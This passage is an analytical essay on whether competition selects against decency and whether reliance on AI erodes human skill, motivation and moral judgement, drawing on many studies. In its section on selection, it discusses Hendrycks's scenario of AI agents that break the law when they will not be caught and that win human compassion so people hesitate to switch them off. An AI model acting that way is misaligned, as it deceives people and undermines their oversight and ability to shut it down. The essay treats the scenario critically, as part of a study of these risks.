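A common rule is possible only if the competitors would prefer to have one. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that Alexander's essay does not adequately separate two problems. One is the problem of an arms race, in which every side would rather have fewer weapons and spend the savings on something else, so they all have a reason to negotiate. The other arises when some values themselves give their holders an advantage. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and to consume resources as fast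 as possible. An AI that wanted to turn everything into paperclips would welcome a truce that avoided waste, because waste leaves fewer paperclips, but locusts would refuse because they want to burn resources.

Locusts are an extreme case, and Carlsmith admits that it is slightly cheating to pick whichever value system would be hardest to beat. But he also lists more ordinary ways that decency can handicap an agent. A decent agent may refuse to lie or steal, have frail humans to protect, or stop to consider whether its plan will cause suffering while a less reflective rival goes ahead. He also suspects that agents drift towards locust-like values when they begin to want power or growth for its own sake, because doing so may help them compete.

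The obvious remedy is to prevent such agents from arising or becoming powerful, but that could itself sacrifice much of what people value. Bostrom thought that steering evolution would require a "singleton", a world order with one decision-maker at the top. Carlsmith compares such control to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. He fears tyranny, as well as stagnation that ends exploration and learning. He still thinks the best futures would need considerable limits on competition. How strict those limits would have to be is hard to judge, because nobody knows how large an advantage bad values would have. One reader of the talk thought it about 80 per cent likely that whoever reached resources in space first could defend them with little effort. If so, locusts might destroy only a modest part of what others valued.

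Governments often defend the AI race as a way of protecting values. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* quotes the former US senator Kyrsten Sinema, who wanted to "make sure that American values are the values of the world". According to the essay, either country is unlikely to get far enough ahead to extend its values globally for long. If that is right, both countries would suffer the harms of racing without gaining the lasting influence that was supposed to justify them. If the selection argument is also right, even a country that won might have given up some of those values while competing.

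### Would selection favour ruthless AI?

Selection could also act on the AI systems that companies choose. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection needs only three conditions: agents differ, later agents keep some features of earlier ones, and some kinds spread more successfully than others. He imagines one company telling its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent may obey the law nearly all the time, but it can break the law when that is profitable, so it earns more on average and other companies copy it.

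People would meanwhile check their agents less. After a year without a serious mistake, supervision looks like a needless expense, and a company that keeps paying for it falls behind its competitors. Hendrycks suggests that some agents may also take on human traits that appeal to people's compassion, which could make them reluctant to switch the agents off. Competition would then turn compassion into an obstacle to control without weakening it.

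The argument assumes that buyers cannot tell the two agents apart or do not care, but many have good reason to avoid an agent that cheats, since it may cheat them. In Gray Swan's tests, some of the most capable models cheated least, which fits this objection. When Carlsmith's audience raised a similar objection, that markets reward people for giving others what they want, he replied that markets respond to wants in proportion to the money behind them. Market pressure favours loyalty to the buyer more reliably than honesty in general, because a buyer will pay for an agent that doesn't deceive them but may be quite happy with one that deceives competitors, tax inspectors or the public.

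### Does competition punish decency?

Trust and fairness can be competitive advantages. People who trust each other spend less on contracts, guards and lawyers. Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer, in *Does Social Capital Have an Economic Payoff?* (1997), compared 29 market economies and found that annual growth was about 0.8 percentage points higher when the share of people who said most people can be trusted was ten points higher. If trust caused that growth, a value that slowed annual growth by two points would make up for it by raising that share by 25 points, and the gap between the most and least trusting countries was more than twice that. But this correlation doesn't establish how much of the growth trust caused, since prosperity may also make people more trusting.

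Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that niceness can win if people are 95 per cent selfish rather than completely selfish. On Alexander's lake, that little unselfishness would not be enough by itself. Steve gains $299 a month by switching off his filter, while the other farms lose a total of $999. He would leave it running only if he cared about a dollar of their losses at least about 30 per cent as much as a dollar of his own, far more than 5 per cent. However, slightly unselfish owners might be willing to enforce a rule. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Moloch Hasn't Won* attributes the farms' failure to their inability to punish those who do not cooperate. A fine of $300 a month would make switching off the filter unprofitable for Steve, even if he were completely selfish.

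The historical record is harder to reconcile with the selection argument, because commercial competition has evidently not eliminated every value that costs money to uphold. Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, while it was the leading industrial power, and many rich countries later extended the vote to women and passed laws against cruelty to animals. In 2010 Joseph Henrich and his colleagues published results from games in which people from 15 societies, including hunter-gatherers and residents of a Missouri town, divided money with anonymous strangers. People in societies that relied more on markets tended to make fairer offers.

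Dafoe replies that decency gave societies an advantage because modern economies and governments needed educated, free and supportive citizens, and that AI could end this need. This is similar to the argument for gradual disempowerment. Dafoe also points out that human life did not obviously improve when people took up farming in the neolithic revolution. Carlsmith adds that about a hundred years of success for liberal societies is a small sample of the possible ways to run a competitive society.

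This reply explains why kindness might stop being an advantage, but people have often cared about others when they had nothing to gain. They came to care about animals, for example, which couldn't vote and whose support nobody needed. A defender of the selection argument could say that rich countries could afford such causes, and would have less to spare if competition intensified. That is possible, but the AI that intensified competition might also make everyone much richer.

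Selection may also be too slow to matter. Bostrom (2009) notes that biological evolution takes many generations to reshape behaviour, and that people's present instincts about having children do not maximise the number of their descendants. Selection between countries can also be slow. If the scrupulous country in the example grew at 4.9 per cent and its rival at 5 per cent, its share would take about 2,000 years to fall from a half to an eighth. Laws, religions and technologies would change many times before then, and the rival might become the more scrupulous of the two.

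For AI agents, however, t in the formula could count periods much shorter than years. Hendrycks argues that the number of generations matters more than the time they take, and that AI generations could be extremely short. If companies replaced their agents every month, and less scrupulous agents gained on scrupulous ones at the same rate per round as in the first example, the scrupulous agents would fall from half of the total to an eighth in a little over eight years. Imitation can be even faster, as it was on the lake. So the objection is strong against claims about human nature, which changes slowly, but much weaker against claims about which agents companies will use and what their managers will tolerate.

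### When a measure replaces the purpose

Competitors may also lose sight of why they are competing. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul described this in a 1954 book, translated into English as *The Technological Society*. He used "technique" to mean "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity, from factory work to advertising and government. Ellul thought that once people can show that one method is more efficient than the others, they adopt it almost automatically, and anyone who objects on other grounds seems sentimental or irrational. People then change their goals to fit the methods they have.

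Ellul was a Christian, but readers can test his argument without accepting his theology. Efficiency is relatively easy to compare and to defend to strangers. A manager can show that a new system handles 20 per cent more cases, while a colleague who thinks it makes the office less humane has no such figure. Over many decisions like this, efficiency will tend to win, even if everyone involved also cares about keeping the office humane.

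Ellul went too far in treating the process as almost automatic. Nearly all countries forbid the sale of kidneys, though a legal market might well supply more of them, and governments have agreed to ban chemical weapons, so people can still turn down an efficient method. But a country gives up little power by banning kidney sales. Leaders who believed that AI would decide the balance of power would find it much harder to refuse it.

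The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains how this change can happen in an individual through what he calls value capture. Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and lets the simple version replace them. A person buys a fitness tracker to become healthier and ends up caring about steps. A student who wanted a law school that suited her own idea of a good career starts to want the highest-ranked one. Nguyen compares such values to clothes bought off the rack. A measure that has to work for everyone leaves out whatever is particular to one person's life, and someone who adopts it stops adjusting their values to fit their own life.

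Nguyen accepts that numbers allow people who have never met to compare results, and that they can protect an unknown applicant from favouritism. He considers a measure harmful when it replaces someone's judgement about what matters rather than informing it.

Benchmark scores are a plausible example of competition changing what people value. A laboratory may set out to build a model that helps people understand the world or do useful work, which is hard to measure. A benchmark provides a number, and public leaderboards make that number something laboratories compete on while investors, customers and journalists follow the results. The score can then rise without any improvement in the model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on one popular leaderboard before it released its Llama 4 models, and that companies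 could choose which results to make public. Even if 27 variants were equally good, the best score would be expected to be about two standard errors above their true level by chance.

However, people who game a leaderboard may know that the score is misleading and want it only for the publicity, so gaming alone does not prove value capture. They have been captured if they see that a higher score no longer means a more useful model and still care mainly about the score. Researchers could look for this in how laboratories spend their time and money, such as whether a team drops work that users want because it would not raise a benchmark score. Developers do replace benchmarks that have become too easy to solve or to game, which suggests that many remember what the tests were for.

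Value capture and selection may reinforce each other. A company that wanted capable AI to cure diseases would have a reason to stop if further capability endangered patients or no longer helped them. A company that had come to want capability for its own sake would not have that reason, so it might get ahead. Its rivals could then feel they had to keep going too, even if they still wanted AI to cure diseases.

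### Can the pursuit of intelligence defeat its own purpose?

C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, argued more radically in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that people could not complete their conquest of nature without losing what they had hoped to gain from it.

Lewis argued that what people call humanity's power over nature turns out to be "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument". His examples were the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. Anyone who can pay may use the first two, but their owners can withhold them from others, or use them to drop bombs and spread propaganda. Contraception, and still more selective breeding, gives one generation power over the next, which has no say. Lewis then imagined a last step in which a few planners, whom he called the Conditioners, learned enough about human nature to decide what later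 generations would value.

The Conditioners would need some basis for the decision. They could not simply follow inherited morality, because they would regard it as another product they could redesign. If they set aside every inherited standard, they would have only their own impulses to guide them, and these come from heredity, digestion and chance. Those natural impulses would then govern everyone, so the final conquest of nature would leave humanity under nature's control.

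The argument does not require belief in God, and Lewis said he was not trying to prove God's existence. He drew his moral standards from many traditions, including Confucian, Hindu, Greek and Jewish ones. A secular reader can accept his point about power, which resembles the objection that obedient AI would concentrate control in a few hands. The step about impulses is weaker, because people rarely have to judge all their values at once. They can use fairness to criticise a custom, or compassion to criticise a rule about fairness, and Lewis allowed for reform from within a moral tradition. Planners could also judge some of their values by others, unless they had rejected all of them.

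AI companies already make a limited version of the Conditioners' choice when they train models to answer moral questions in a particular way. This training shapes users only indirectly, and users can argue with the models or use something else. Lewis's argument would apply more closely if a few companies could shape the values of a whole generation and nobody outside them could object effectively.

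The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is a formal letter of Catholic teaching on protecting the human person in the time of AI. Leo signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of workers in the industrial age. People can share its concern without thinking that intelligence is bad. The danger would be a society that treats intelligence as an absolute and neglects affection, will and relationships.

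The argument for this danger might start from the claim that people want intelligence largely for what it lets them do for someone or something they care about. Dario Amodei's interest in AI, for example, began with diseases that had affected his family. But attention, money and status are limited. A society that honours intelligence and efficiency above everything else will give less of all three to the relationships that made people want intelligence, so it may become much more capable while those relationships weaken.

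A hospital example shows what would have to happen for competition over AI to change what a society values. Suppose AI halves the time that nurses spend on records. If managers care most about efficiency, they may employ half as many nurses for that work or give each nurse more patients, leaving nobody with time to sit with a frightened patient. If they care most about the patients, the same technology can give nurses more time at the bedside. An outsider could tell which was happening by finding out how the saved time was used.

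Much of the argument depends on the word "absolute". Anything people treat as absolute, whether intelligence, money or football, will overshadow the rest of life, so that part of the claim is close to true by definition. The claim that competition over AI leads people to treat intelligence this way needs evidence. The companies' behaviour provides some evidence, because people who fear a catastrophe keep building anyway. But most of them give reasons other than a love of intelligence, such as curing disease or keeping authoritarian governments from taking the lead. A race can make people act as though capability matters more than anything else, even when they privately believe it doesn't.

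More capable AI could even lead people to value affection and loyalty more. People who can no longer take pride in being the most intelligent beings on Earth may decide that intelligence was never what mattered most. Chess players kept playing after computers began to beat them, but they play for pleasure, mostly at their own expense. A nurse's kindness, by contrast, depends on an employer who will pay for the time it takes, and an employer under pressure from cheaper competitors may be unable to do so, however much people admire that kindness.

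## Does relying on AI weaken curiosity, effort and skill?

People could lose some of the qualities behind discovery even without pressure from competitors. Someone who can get an answer from AI has less need to work it out, so they may get worse at doing so. Many people expect AI to make humans less creative, but only testing people without it can show whether they are right.

The work people produce with AI is a poor measure of their own skill, since the AI may have supplied all of the improvement. Asking people whether their skills have faded is easy, but they may overestimate or underestimate the loss. Measured losses also differ in kind. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, distinguishes deskilling, the loss of an ability someone already had, from "never-skilling", in which a learner fails to acquire an ability at all, and "mis-skilling",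 in which a learner acquires a faulty version that seems correct. A surgeon with twenty years' practice can suffer only deskilling in the operations she already performs, while a student is more at risk of never-skilling and mis-skilling. Moral judgement may need practice as well, but most of the experiments concern subjects such as arithmetic, code and medicine.

### Do people try less hard after using AI?

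People can find unaided work dull after using a chatbot. *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) describes four experiments in which Yukun Liu, Suqing Wu and their co-authors gave about 3,500 people office tasks, such as drafting an email or writing a subordinate's performance review. Some used ChatGPT for one task and then did another alone, while others did both alone. When people switched from using ChatGPT to working alone, their intrinsic motivation (interest in a task for its own sake) fell by 11 per cent and their boredom rose by 20 per cent.

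The experiments measured how people said they felt shortly afterwards. People who go back to working without AI may find it tiresome without having lost any skill. Few people write performance reviews out of curiosity, so the experiments also provide little evidence about what motivates researchers.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured behaviour instead. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three randomised experiments. One group worked on a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone worked on the same three final problems alone. People could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated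 skipping as a sign of giving up.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group / control group | Skipped: AI group / control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first row probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but weak participants with AI could reach three by copying. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, which left more weak participants in the AI group. The second experiment avoided this imbalance with a short test before anyone used AI. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to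 chance.

In that second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. Those people solved 65 per cent of the final problems, against 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints and 77 per cent for the control group. This suggests that asking for answers hurt performance, but people chose for themselves how to use the AI. Those who had the AI but ignored it solved 89 per cent, well above the control group. All the groups had done about equally well beforehand, so the people who ignored the AI may have been more determined.

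The control group had also just practised on a dozen problems by hand, so some of the gap may reflect practice that the AI group missed rather than ability that it lost. Each experiment lasted about 15 minutes, and nobody retested the participants the next day. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so the skipping shows how people treat a task that hardly matters to them. Liu and colleagues fear that the effects could build up over months of daily use, but their experiments were too short to test this.

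Other research on motivation gives mixed results. *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout* followed employees over two waves and linked AI use to later burnout through lower intrinsic motivation. In education, *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which AI-assisted teaching motivated students more than conventional teaching did. One reason for the difference may be how much of the task people do themselves. A student who comes to understand a problem with an AI's help gains a sense of competence that a manager doesn't get from saving time by pasting in a finished review. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports that a passive role early in creative work can make people less satisfied and their work worse, and that this may harm the best writers most.

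### What do people learn when AI helps with the work?

Programmers often have to learn new tools on the job, which makes them good subjects for a study of never-skilling. In the Anthropic study *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used it before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

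The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17 per cent difference, though 4.15 is about 15 per cent of 27. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

The largest gap was in debugging, which means finding and explaining errors in code. People without AI had typically run into three errors, compared with one for people with AI, and had to fix them themselves. Shen and Tamkin think this struggle taught them how the library worked.

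They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
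| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI repeatedly find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69 per cent and the other twelve about 33 per cent. Those who asked the AI to help them understand seem to have learned about as much as people without AI. Each row has only two to seven people, and nobody was assigned to a row at random, so the table is useful for forming hypotheses but doesn't prove that asking for explanations protects learning.

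More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, so the study is weaker evidence about beginners than its discussion of "novice workers" might suggest. Participants received a flat fee and had no reason to remember Trio afterwards. Shen and Tamkin did not test agents, but they plausibly expect them to do more harm than their chat assistant did, since an agent leaves even less for the programmer to do.

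In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, after stricter warnings, about 25 per cent still did. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Many online experiments merely ask people not to use AI, so their no-AI groups may include people who used it.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a much larger and longer study, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. It looked for signs in their practice records that AI was replacing their own effort. Stronger signs were associated with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those who had qualified for elite student contests, which forbid AI. Among newer competitors who reached the leading university contest, those whose records shifted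 most towards these signs tended to do better without AI.

The paper's explanation is that AI helps some people practise and lets others avoid practice, and that a contest without AI screens out those who avoided it. But the researchers inferred AI use from traces rather than observing it. People who were already losing interest might also have turned to AI, so slower growth could be a cause of AI use as well as a result.

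AI companies' records of millions of conversations do not settle the question either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that these records show people using skills they already have, but reveal little about whether they are forming new ones. It reports that in controlled experiments, people repeatedly do better work with AI but show flat or lower ability without it, and that the results depend a great deal on how the AI interacts with the learner. It does not conclude that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

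### Do experts lose skills they already had?

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer, on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and his colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres had performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent after (summarised in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

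The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, so they are very unlikely to have lost their skill in three months. They might instead have got used to waiting for the software's markers. Zhou mentions an earlier study in which people's eyes moved less across the image when AI was on. Differences between the patients may also explain the drop. More of the earlier patients were women and fewer were sedated, and although the researchers adjusted for several differences, they could have missed others. They also did not report how long doctors spent looking while withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects what doctors find. The average number of adenomas per examination fell too, but not by enough to rule out chance.

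In a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the fall as "skill reallocation". If software reliably spots growths, doctors may practise spotting less and pay more attention to cleaning the bowel wall, reaching blind spots or deciding what to do next. That would be a sensible trade as long as hospitals made sure someone could still work without the software. But nobody measured whether the Polish doctors had improved at anything else, so the data don't support the letter's claim that the study shows reallocation happening. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and called for better trials.

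*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later Norwegian trial that found no such loss. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of patients before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the last figure was no better or worse than the first. Experienced doctors' rates hardly changed, at 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent.

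This trial also has weaknesses. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, there was no parallel group that never used AI, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were an estimated 7 per cent lower after AI than before, with a margin of error from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. The Norwegian results are therefore consistent with a modest decline, but hard to reconcile with the Polish estimate of 31 per cent. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable benefit from the software, so they may never have come to rely on it, in which case they would have had little reason to lose skill by using it.

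*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of 42 professionals at a North American hospital system that had introduced AI to help plan radiation treatment. Planning became 15 per cent faster, but after some months one cancer specialist said, "My intuition is rusting". Another comment was that the AI's suggestions were accepted even though they couldn't be explained.

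The researchers relied on interviews, workshops and sessions in which people thought aloud. They did not test whether anyone planned treatments worse without the AI, so this is evidence of hasty approval and of worry about lost skill, but not of skill loss itself. The year of observation is still an advantage over experiments that last fifteen minutes.

### Do people think less critically?

Two widely reported studies from 2025 are weaker evidence than their reputation suggests. In one, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used AI at work and collected 936 examples of how they had used it. People who trusted the AI more reported thinking less critically, and those who trusted themselves more reported thinking more critically. Many said they had shifted from gathering information to checking it.

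Shen and Tamkin note that surveys like this cannot establish cause. People may trust AI most on easy tasks, which need little critical thought with or without it. Someone who checks a routine email less carefully than a contract may be using good judgement. The survey also relied on people's own estimates of their effort.

Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. When people from the ChatGPT group wrote without it in a later session, they still showed weaker connectivity than practised unaided writers.

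It is easy to understand why participants failed to quote their essays, because people remember less of what they did not write. The brain recordings are harder to interpret, but the study does not show that ChatGPT damages the brain. Lower connectivity during an easier task may mean only that the task was easier, just as a cyclist's heart beats more slowly on an electric bicycle. Only 18 people returned for the later session, and those who had written without help all along had more practice at it. Liu and colleagues, who share the concern about lost ability, list the study among those limited by small samples.

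For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), Hümmer, Durner and colleagues surveyed students and staff at a German institute in three waves over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Daily AI use rose from 52.4 per cent of participants in the first wave to 95.7 per cent in the last. The paper reports accuracy of 95.2 per cent on a simple percentage problem and 47.8 per cent on a complex optimisation problem. These figures compare problems of different difficulty, not performance over time, so they do not show that anyone lost skill.

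The three highest of the four accuracy figures correspond to fractions of 21 people and the lowest to a fraction of 23, so the same people may not have attempted every problem. The study also had no control group. It does suggest that people were overconfident, because on the hardest problem their belief that the answer was right exceeded their accuracy by almost 35 percentage points. People who cannot solve a problem may also be unable to tell whether a machine has solved it.

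The wider literature on AI and cognition is thin. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, gathered 584 empirical papers, but only 21 concerned AI, and most of those relied on self-reports. They searched only for harms, so their collection cannot show whether the benefits outweigh the harms. They also note that broader reviews found earlier alarms about smartphones and "digital dementia" vastly overstated.

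### Can AI teach instead of answering?

In a field experiment in Turkish high schools, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand students practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot that gave answers, with a version that gave hints prepared by teachers, or without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but its users then did 17 per cent worse than the control group in an exam without AI. Students given hints improved far more during practice and did about as well as the control group in the exam, so the hints prevented the harm but produced no lasting gain.

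Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with an AI tutor and another in a well-taught class. The students learned about twice as much from the AI, in less time. Teachers had designed the tutor carefully, with worked solutions and instructions to reveal one step at a time. The experiment covered only two lessons, and students took the tests immediately, so it is better evidence of what AI can do for a motivated student than of what chatbots usually do.

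A Stanford review in November 2026 found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* In those 52, students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

Some school systems have restricted AI without waiting for better evidence. Education Week reported in September that New York City had announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students. These rules prevent students from using AI as a tutor as well as to do their homework. But a school that allowed only tutoring would have to stop students from asking AI for the answer, and Shen and Tamkin could not stop a quarter of the paid adults in their study from doing so. A ban is easier to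 defend for young children, who still have to learn the most basic skills, than for older students who will soon work with AI.

### Does AI narrow the questions scientists ask?

Published papers offer a test on a much larger scale, because they record what scientists chose to study. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which Nature later published, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI tools published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and began leading research projects 1.37 years earlier. Yet AI-assisted work as a whole covered a narrower range of topics (4.63 per cent narrower in the Nature version) and moved towards areas that already had plenty of data.

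The career figures don't show what AI would do for an average scientist, since ambitious or well-funded scientists may be the first to adopt it. The narrowing is fairly small, and much of the data predates chatbots. It may come from scientists each following a good opportunity, so that questions with little data get less attention, rather than from a loss of curiosity. The paper also found less follow-on work between scientists, and suggests that AI tools are automating established fields more than opening new ones.

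*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. Papers that adopted AI tended to be more novel and to have more impact, both soon after publication and in the long run. Novelty and impact depended on how scientists used AI, and were high where they had adapted it creatively to the problems of their own field. Both studies could be right, because individual papers can combine ideas in new ways while papers as a group concentrate on fewer areas. Neither study measures curiosity directly, and a scientist who publishes three times as much might be exploring eagerly or chasing citations.

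### Do people stop trying when machines are better?

The board game Go is the most encouraging case. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to judge 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves barely changed for decades, then rose markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also began making more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position.

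Some of the gain may come from memorising openings that the programs often play, and a similar program judged the players' moves. Still, if relying on AI always weakened people's thinking, professional Go players should have been among the first affected. They could not consult AI during a match, so they had a reason to learn from it that office workers often lack.

Lee himself retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best human player, there was an entity that could not be defeated. A superior machine can evidently improve the play of a whole profession and still take away one person's reason to play. In chess, there is no sign that computers ended interest in the game. Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022, 25 years after a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, although many of those accounts are inactive, and the pandemic and a popular television series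 brought in new players.

Unlike players, who can keep computers out of a tournament, mathematicians cannot stop them from proving a theorem first. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about which computing tasks are hard to solve even approximately. In "The Mathocalypse", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Mathematicians could regard a machine as a tool when it only checked millions of cases, but a machine that finds the original idea competes with them for the part of the work that many of them enjoy most.

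How AI results affect mathematicians' motives depends on what they wanted from the work. William Thurston argued in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that mathematicians' purpose is to help people understand mathematics, and that producing theorems is only part of this. Terence Tao's response to another AI result fits that view. In July 2026, after an AI model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, Tao wrote "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample". He noted that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the counterexample. It was also extremely quick to verify, so anyone could soon be sure that the conjecture was false, but Tao still thought the counterexample was worth trying to understand.

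People who want to understand why a result is true may therefore have more to do after an AI proves it, though those who want to be the first to know have less to hope for. A decline is less likely to appear first among established mathematicians, because they already have the training and the habit. A student deciding whether to spend ten years acquiring them has more reason to hesitate.

### The irony of automation

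In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why a loss of skill could become a loss of control. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave people to handle the rest, including emergencies the designers did not foresee. But operators who seldom run a process by hand lose the skill to do so, and people are bad at watching closely for something that rarely happens. Operators also get less practice before a failure when the machine is more reliable. Bainbridge warned that the first automated plants depended on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

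Aviation shows both the danger of relying on automation and a way to manage it. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft, which could still fly, and did not recover. All 228 people on board died. Yet air travel became much safer over the decades in which it became more automated. Some loss of manual skill may be acceptable if automation prevents more accidents than it causes and pilots keep practising for its failures.

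*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent asks its user to approve one step after another, until the user stops paying close attention. The agent also does the work that would have taught the user to recognise a bad step. Developers often train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could teach later models that bad steps are acceptable.

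This is an argument rather than a new experiment. Some of its support comes from the reports of rusting intuition and the MIT essay study, neither of which measured anyone's ability to oversee an agent. It also combines loss of skill with the problem that agents produce more than anyone can read, and practice would not solve the second problem.

The closest experimental evidence on loss of skill comes from Shen and Tamkin, who found that people who learned with AI fell furthest behind the others at debugging. Much of supervising a coding agent is finding faults in code. The result so far rests on one quiz about one software library, but if it held for professionals over several years, it would support the claim that people who lose skills through AI become less able to correct it.

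Mitchell and colleagues recommend interfaces that make people stop and think at important moments, rotation between tasks, and routines that preserve skill. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods with the AI switched off and to record how well doctors perform with and without it. These measures take time, and a hospital or software company that adopts them when its competitors don't will look less efficient. Airlines face less of this problem because regulators require every airline's pilots to train and pass regular checks in simulators. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but that does not ensure that the people overseeing them could still do the work themselves.

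## Does relying on AI weaken honesty, care and moral judgement?

People who oversee an AI system may have to judge whether its actions are morally right as well as technically correct. If moral judgement improves with practice, people who let AI make their moral decisions might get worse at making them. In *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, Green calls this loss moral deskilling and credits the idea to a 2015 paper by the philosopher Shannon Vallor.

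Vallor follows Aristotle, who thought that people become honest or kind by repeatedly acting honestly or kindly. They also develop practical wisdom this way, which is the ability to see what a situation calls for when no rule settles it. A nurse learns to break bad news by doing it, sometimes poorly, and noticing how patients react. Vallor's examples of technologies that could reduce this kind of practice include automated weapons, new media and social robots. A robot that looks after an elderly parent spares the family exhausting work, but they may also learn patience by doing that work. Vallor does not think the loss of moral skills is inevitable, and argues that technology could also improve them.

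One practical worry is that people may need the skills they hand over to AI if it fails. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) adds that some skills are part of a good life. People would be no better off if an AI did all the thinking about their goals for them. More reliable AI would address only the practical worry.

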